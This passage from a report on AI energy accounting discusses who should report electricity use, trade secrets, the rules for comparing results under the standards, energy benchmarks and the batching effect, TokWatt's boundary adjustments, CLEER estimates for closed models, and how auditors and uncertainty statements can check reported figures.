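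A law could require reports from the larger hosts instead. Suppose ten cloud companies each use 3,000 MWh a year running the model for paying customers, and 5,000 hobbyists run it at home for two hours a day on machines that draw 300 watts. The hobbyists use about 1,100 MWh a year in total, so requiring reports from the ten hosts would cover 96 per cent of the electricity. The host is also the right company to report, because it chooses the chips and decides how many requests to process together.

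This works only where the host sells the model as a service. If a bank rents ordinary servers and installs the model itself, the cloud company doesn't know what is running on them. The law would have to require the bank to report the model's electricity use, at least above some threshold, or accept that this use goes unreported. Holding Lumen responsible for the bank's use would be unfair and would discourage developers from publishing their models.

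### Trade secrets

Providers have a reasonable case for keeping some of these figures private, because they describe what it costs to run the business. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which argues for more disclosure, accepts that providers have a legitimate interest in protecting data on energy use per model, batch sizes, chip utilization, the length of training runs, how often they replace hardware and how many tokens a model will produce over its life.

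Figures that look harmless separately can also reveal more when combined. If Lumen published that it used 46,000 MWh for inference and an average of 0.5 watt-hours per thousand tokens, anyone could calculate that its models had processed 92 trillion tokens. A competitor could then use Lumen's price list to estimate its sales and profit margins. The risk is greatest for a company with a single model, because a large company can hide more detail in a total.

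Hosts also worry about revealing confidential business information. When South Cloud tells Lumen how much electricity Tailor's version uses, Lumen can tell how well Tailor's product is selling, and Lumen might sell a competing product for insurance claims. South Cloud could give Lumen one total for all the versions built by other companies, but with only one such version, the total is Tailor's figure. Sending Tailor's figure directly to the regulator would be safer.

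*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests that a provider could publish only its training emissions per million tokens. A value of 0.1 kg could mean 10,000 tonnes spread over 100 trillion tokens, or 50,000 tonnes over 500 trillion. This protects the provider but prevents readers from checking the forecast behind the number.

Companies have a much stronger case for keeping batch sizes secret than for keeping annual electricity use secret. On its own, Lumen's 46,000 MWh could represent 92 trillion tokens, or 23 trillion at four times the energy each. Delaying publication also protects companies. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, so a competitor that read last year's figure would learn little about Google's present costs. Some companies already publish some of the information that others call too sensitive. Google reports energy per prompt, and Meta reports chip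 hours and emissions for each Llama release. They may have less to lose, since Meta gives those models away and Google's median doesn't reveal how many prompts it serves.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lists the model name, energy per thousand tokens, emissions and serving region as the most important data for customers, but lets providers decide what to share. Providers with favorable figures are the most likely to volunteer them. A regulator could instead receive all the data in confidence and publish the annual totals, delaying token counts or giving them as ranges.

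## Comparing and checking reported figures

L.1410 does not support comparing Lumen's annual total with a competitor's, because ETSI leaves comparisons between different organisations' results outside the standard's scope. Readers would still make that comparison if a regulator published the two totals side by side.

### What the standards require for a comparison

As an exception, ETSI (2025) supports comparisons if one person or organisation produces all the results with the same standard, LCA software and databases. A third party must first review any results meant for outsiders. Analysts who compare goods must also assume the same operating lifetime for each, unless the lifetimes really differ. Otherwise, a manufacturer could assume eight years for its own server and four for a rival's, halving its own server's yearly share of manufacturing emissions.

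A laboratory that tests twenty models can meet these conditions, but companies that each report on their own model can meet them only if somebody sets the assumptions for all of them in advance.

ISO 14044 has stricter rules for comparative assertions, which are claims that one product is environmentally better than, or as good as, a competing product with the same function. Before a company makes such a claim in public, it must compare both products using the same functional unit and equivalent boundaries, data quality and allocation rules, and a panel must review the study. The study must include an impact assessment as well as an inventory. Lumen could therefore publish its electricity use per answer, but under ISO's rules it could not use that figure alone to advertise its chatbot as greener than another. A panel review for every pair of models would be slow, given that a provider may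 replace a model within months.

Makers of other products deal with this problem through product category rules, which settle the open choices for a whole type of product. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government site on standards, lists EN 50693 (2019) as the European standard with such rules for electronic and electrical products. L.1410 contains some similar rules. For computing goods, ETSI prescribes a functional unit of either one year's use or use over the whole lifetime. Its example for a storage server is one terabyte of formatted capacity for one year, so a manufacturer can't choose a different quantity to get a better result.

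AI systems have nothing this specific yet. The example unit for text in L.1801 doesn't specify the numbers of tokens, and ETSI (2026) only advises analysts to choose a unit suitable for comparison "as needed". One analyst could test answers of 50 tokens and another answers of 5,000, and both would follow the standard. Category rules for chatbots would have to set those numbers, a minimum quality and a maximum waiting time, and specify which equipment to count and where to meter it.

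### Standard tests and metered service

Researchers can measure AI energy use by giving every model the same questions on the same hardware, or a provider can meter the electricity its service uses with real customers. The first figure is like the energy label on a fridge, which comes from a laboratory test under fixed conditions. The second is like the electricity the fridge uses at home, which also depends on how warm the kitchen is and how often somebody opens the door.

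AI Energy Score, a standard test hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, rates each model from one to five stars. According to Bahi, it measures GPU energy in standardised runs on Nvidia H100 accelerators. At launch, it covered 166 models and ten tasks, including text generation, summarisation and image generation, according to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*.

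Hugging Face awards the stars by dividing the range of GPU energy for a task into five equal bands. Suppose five models use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 watt-hours for the same test. Each band is 8 watt-hours wide, and the models get five, four, three, two and one stars. If somebody then adds a model that uses 260 watt-hours, each band becomes 50 watt-hours wide and all five original models get five stars. A rating therefore applies only to one edition of the leaderboard, which Hugging Face updates about twice a year.

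Text-generation models are also divided into three size classes and rated only against others in their class, so a large model with five stars may use far more energy than a small one with two. The ratings help a buyer who has already decided on a large model, but they could mislead one who would be equally happy with a small one.

Anyone can test an open model, but a closed model's owner runs the test in its own environment and uploads the logs. AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* requires the owner to confirm that the logs are accurate and unaltered, and allows the scheme to publish the energy results but not the confidential settings. This is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but if a label affected sales, the scheme would need a way to check that the tested model was the one customers use.

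The ML.ENERGY Benchmark, from a team at the University of Michigan, measures energy use under conditions closer to real service. It runs open models on software that companies also use to serve customers, processes many requests together in batches, and reports the accelerators' energy in joules per output token (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). According to the University of Michigan (2026), a model's energy use depends on both the batch size and the software that assigns memory to requests. The team's tool can search these settings for the most efficient combination that meets a user's needs.

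Both tests measure only the electricity used by the accelerators. They can still rank models fairly if the rest of the server uses about the same share of electricity for each model, but their results understate the energy used to produce an answer.

### Why testing one request at a time can mislead

Bahi notes that *TokWatt*'s values for older tasks, such as text classification, are based on a study that ran models without batching. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they can rank models' energy use incorrectly for a busy service.

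Requests in a batch share the work of fetching the model's parameters, but not the work of reading the data stored for each conversation. Suppose model A has fewer parameters than model B but stores more data for each conversation. Fetching the parameters takes 2 watt-hours per thousand tokens for A and 6 for B, divided by the number of requests in the batch. Everything else takes 0.2 watt-hours per thousand tokens for A and 0.05 for B, regardless of batch size.

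| Requests processed together | Model A (Wh per 1,000 tokens) | Model B (Wh per 1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 6.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

With one request at a time, B uses almost three times as much energy as A. With 50 simultaneous requests, it uses about 30 per cent less. B starts to use less energy than A at around 27 requests. An insurer that runs the model for a few dozen employees might care most about the first two rows, and the operator of a public chatbot with millions of users about the last. A single test result can't serve both, so a good test would cover several loads, with results published for each.

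### A label or a total

Labels should be based on a standard test, because energy use metered in real service depends heavily on what customers do with the model. If two companies run the same model on the same machines, one for short greetings and the other for programming, the second might report twenty times as much energy per prompt. Buyers could not judge the model from labels showing those figures.

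An annual energy total has to come from meters because no test includes machines left idle at night, and to estimate the total from tests, researchers would have to guess how many long documents people uploaded. A developer could also tune a model to use less energy on known test questions, and the savings might not carry over to other people's questions.

Metered figures and standard test results are useful together. Lumen's model and Tailor's version of it used a metered 46,000 MWh to process 92 trillion tokens. If a standard test that covered the whole server and the building gave 0.4 watt-hours per thousand tokens, those tokens should have taken 36,800 MWh. The metered figure is 25 per cent higher, which idle machines or unusually long conversations could plausibly explain. If it were four times the test result, either the service would be running very inefficiently or the test would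 be unrealistic. A metered figure below the test result would be the most suspicious, because the report might have left out some machines.

### How *TokWatt* aligns 134 estimates

Until providers report energy use on a common basis, researchers have to adjust the published figures to compare them. In *TokWatt*, Bahi recorded whether each of 134 estimates counts accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, building overhead and hardware manufacture. The aim was to adjust them all to the same boundary, which includes the whole server and building overhead but excludes idle capacity and manufacture. Of these estimates, 132 have an energy value.

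| What the published estimate counts | Multiplied by | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, but not the rest of the server | 1.72 | 3 |
| The server, but not building overhead | 1.13 | 19 |
| At least both, or approximates them, or does not state its boundary | 1 | 110 |

The factor of 1.72 comes from Google's measurement, in which accelerators accounted for 58 per cent of the energy of the median prompt (1 / 0.58 = 1.72). The factor of 1.13 is the median of four PUE values reported or assumed in the database's sources: 1.09 for Google, 1.12 for Microsoft, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.27 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

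The first factor does not quite match the intended boundary because Google's full figure includes idle machines, which account for 10 per cent of it, and Bahi's boundary excludes them. Without them, the factor would be about 1.55. Epoch AI multiplies accelerator power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, including network switches and storage, and uses a PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in the United States in 2023, which together give a higher factor of 2.07.

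The choice of factor hardly affects most of the database, because Bahi applied the larger one to only three estimates. When Bahi recalculated seven of the reference values with different factors and with no adjustment, five did not change and the other two changed by at most 12 per cent. The value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours even without adjustment.

Bahi found that even after adjusting for different boundaries, 33 estimates of the energy used for a short chat answer ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of 100. The lowest is for an open model with only 8 billion parameters, and the highest is a 2023 estimate based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. The largest correction was a factor of 1.72, so different boundaries can explain only a small part of the disagreement over short answers.

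The range is narrower among estimates for similar services. Five estimates cover the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, and they range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours, a factor of 1.8. Google measured one, OpenAI published one, and separate groups calculated the other three. Adding modelled estimates for answers from two other commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, widens the range to a factor of 4.

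The agreement among these five estimates is the best evidence that outsiders can roughly estimate an ordinary chatbot's energy use, but it is weaker than it looks because the estimates don't measure the same thing. Google's figure is for a median prompt, while OpenAI's is for an "average" one. OpenAI also doesn't say what its figure includes, so Bahi left it at 0.34 Wh. If OpenAI counted only accelerators, the adjusted figure would be 0.58 Wh, and the highest of the five estimates would be 2.4 times the lowest.

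### What the alignment cannot correct

Bahi could test the method on Google's paper, which gives both a full figure of 0.24 watt-hours and a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours for active accelerators. Multiplying 0.10 by 1.72 gives 0.17, or 72 per cent of the full figure. The result falls short mainly because Google chose efficient, busy data centres for the narrower figure. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the 1.72 comes from the same paper.

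No boundary factor can remove differences in how busy the machines are. Bahi also lists batching, hardware generation, quantisation (storing parameters with fewer bits) and serving software among the differences that remain. Suppose a laboratory measures 0.10 watt-hours on fully loaded accelerators, and a small company runs the same model at a third of that load. The company's real figure might be two or three times as high, but *TokWatt* would multiply both figures by the same number.

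The database also depends heavily on a few sources. A single modelling study supplied 91 of the 134 rows, including 9 of the 10 used to calculate the reference value for a reasoning answer. Twelve of the 19 reference values are each based on one source. Bahi says the database is not meant for regulatory reporting, or for ranking commercial products as if its values had been audited. A regulator could still use it to spot a strange figure, such as a claim that a chatbot needs a hundredth of the energy of its competitors.

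### Estimating closed models from outside

The study with 91 rows is *How hungry is AI?* by Jegham and colleagues (2025). They estimated energy use from the speed and response times of dozens of commercial models and from assumptions about the hardware and the PUE. Their estimate for a short question to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was 0.42 watt-hours, about a quarter more than the 0.34 that OpenAI's chief executive later gave. The uncertainty is much larger for reasoning models, for which the range in *TokWatt*, which relies mostly on this study, is 1.1 to 34 watt-hours per answer.

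Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, also published before OpenAI's figure, put a typical GPT-4o query at roughly 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the older estimate of 3. Epoch AI attributed the difference to more efficient models and chips and to unrealistic token counts in the earlier work. Its estimate was only 12 per cent below OpenAI's number, and the agreement is more informative because the estimate came first and could not have been adjusted to match. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two figures cover the same equipment.

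Calculators such as EcoLogits, which estimate the footprint of individual calls to AI services, can give different answers for the same call. Prismatic Labs, which offers a calculator based on the work of Jegham and colleagues, gives two reasons. First, some tools apply one average energy per token to prompts of all lengths, although short prompts use more energy per token because each request has some fixed overhead. Second, some tools assume a worldwide PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, while others use each company's own figure, such as 1.10 for Google. The choice of PUE alone can change a result by up to 18 per cent.

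The newest of these methods is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which the Sustainable AI Group launched in September 2026. The group's founders are Sasha Luccioni, formerly of Hugging Face, and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce. They tested more than 20 open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in over 2,400 runs, varying the hardware, the batch size and how the models were spread over several chips. They then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar performance, and estimated its energy use from the power curves they had measured.

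According to Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, matching a provider's service to a tested configuration depends largely on speed, which can be misleading. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and serves 100 users at 40 tokens a second each, so that it uses 0.69 watt-hours per thousand tokens. If it instead serves 20 users at 100 tokens a second each, for the same power, the figure doubles to 1.39. An outsider who saw only the faster answers might take the model for a smaller, more efficient one. Testing many configurations, as the researchers did, shows the range of possible figures but not which configuration the provider uses.

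By these estimates, energy use for the same task can differ more than 30-fold between models, and a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper model used more energy, which is another reason not to allocate energy by price.

The Sustainable AI Group's dashboard compares models on the same number of tokens, using workloads from public records of chats and coding-agent sessions. This isolates energy per token, but a model that writes twice as much as its competitors for the same task will look more efficient than it is. Saporiti reported in October that Anthropic's models had the highest estimates and OpenAI's and Google's newest models, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, were still missing.

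There is little to check CLEER against. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) points out that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap he hopes providers who think the estimates are wrong will prove it with data. Even a close match with Google's figure for Gemini would do little to confirm the estimates, because the group could not measure Google's chips and anchored its estimates to the accelerator energy in Google's paper.

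Much of the field now relies on Google's paper. It supplies the 1.72 in *TokWatt*, the starting point for Gemini in CLEER and the default values per token in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. An error in Google's power readings or prompt counts would affect all three, so their agreement with one another would not reveal it.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor with access to the companies' records could check reported figures much better than an outside modeller could. The four most important kinds of record each cover something the others leave out.

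| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills, and fuel records for on-site generation | Total energy of the site | Which customer or model used it |
| Meter logs | Energy of each server or rack, hour by hour | What the machines were computing |
| Job records | Which model ran on which machine, and when | How much electricity the machine used |
| Request and token counts | How much work the service did | How much energy each request took |

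Suppose the utility bills of South Cloud, the host that served Lumen's model, show 120,000 MWh for the year and the meters on its computing equipment show 100,000, which confirms a PUE of 1.2. The individual servers' readings add up to 98,500 MWh, and network switches account for the other 1,500. According to South Cloud, Lumen's model, Tailor's version and their reserve used 49,100 MWh including overhead, or about 40,900 at the servers. Other customers should then account for the remaining 57,600 MWh at the servers. If South Cloud's reports to them add up to only 50,000, then 7,600 MWh is unaccounted for, and the auditor can look for machines that drew power while the job records showed no customer.

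The same check works with machine hours. A thousand servers have 8.76 million hours in a year, and every hour should belong to a model, another service, the reserve or a repair. This is probably the best way to find out whether a company has moved idle machines into a pool it does not report.

A company writes its own job records and request counts, so an auditor needs some outside evidence. Electricity bills come from the power company, and customers have invoices that list their tokens, though these don't cover free users. The auditor could also send the chatbot a few thousand questions without warning and check that they appear in the logs. To check the meters, the auditor could install a second meter on each of a random sample of servers for a week.

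One audit of a host would be enough for all the providers that rent from it. South Cloud could have its readings and its PUE audited once a year and give the result to Lumen, Tailor and its other customers. Lumen's own auditor would then only need to check how Lumen combined the figures.

An audit could not verify every reported figure. An auditor can confirm that Lumen's training run used 24,000 MWh, but not that the model will produce a trillion answers. Auditors can also check whether a company followed its allocation rule, though they can't tell from the records whether another rule would have been fairer.

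### Reporting uncertainty

A statement of uncertainty is more useful if it identifies the sources of error, such as inaccurate meters, missing readings or estimates. Suppose that, of the 46,000 MWh used for answers, South Cloud metered 40,000 with a possible error of 2 per cent (800 MWh) and estimated the other 6,000, for Tailor's version, with a possible error of 30 per cent (1,800 MWh). If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 800² + 1,800², or about 1,970 MWh, a little over 4 per cent of the total. Most of it comes from the estimated part, which is only about an eighth of the electricity. Lumen could state this in one line so that readers know which figure needs improving.

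Errors that affect every reading in the same way don't shrink as the number of readings grows. Garland and Heneghan allowed for this in their simulation of a university's AI use. When they checked processing speeds against public measurements, the typical gap was a factor of about 1.6. They treated this gap as uncertainty and did not correct their central estimate for it. In each simulated case, they multiplied the energy of all requests in the same group by the same random factor, which averages one and lies between about 0.36 and 2.2 in 95 per cent of cases. If they had drawn a new factor for each of 17 million messages, the errors would have cancelled out and the total would have looked almost certain. The check covers only speed, so errors in the assumed power would add to this uncertainty.

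A plus-or-minus figure is a poor way to express differences that come from accounting choices rather than measurement errors. If allocating a shared reserve by peak use instead of normal use raises a model's total from 50,000 to 54,000 MWh, the difference doesn't mean that either figure is wrong. A provider should report the total under the prescribed rule and can give the other in a note.

A provider should also explain what its range means. Bahi's range for each task combines the lowest and highest values from sources that report different kinds of interval, including standard deviations and the results of different scenarios, so it has no fixed probability of containing the true value. Of the 134 estimates, 31 have no interval. A range that a provider said had a 95% chance of containing the true value would be more informative than most published figures.

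Two models can sometimes be ranked even when both figures are quite uncertain. If one laboratory tests both on the same server with a meter that reads 5 per cent too low, both results are too low by the same proportion and their order is still correct. But if two companies report 0.30 and 0.34 watt-hours from their own meters, each with an independent error of up to 20 per cent, readers cannot tell which model uses less energy.
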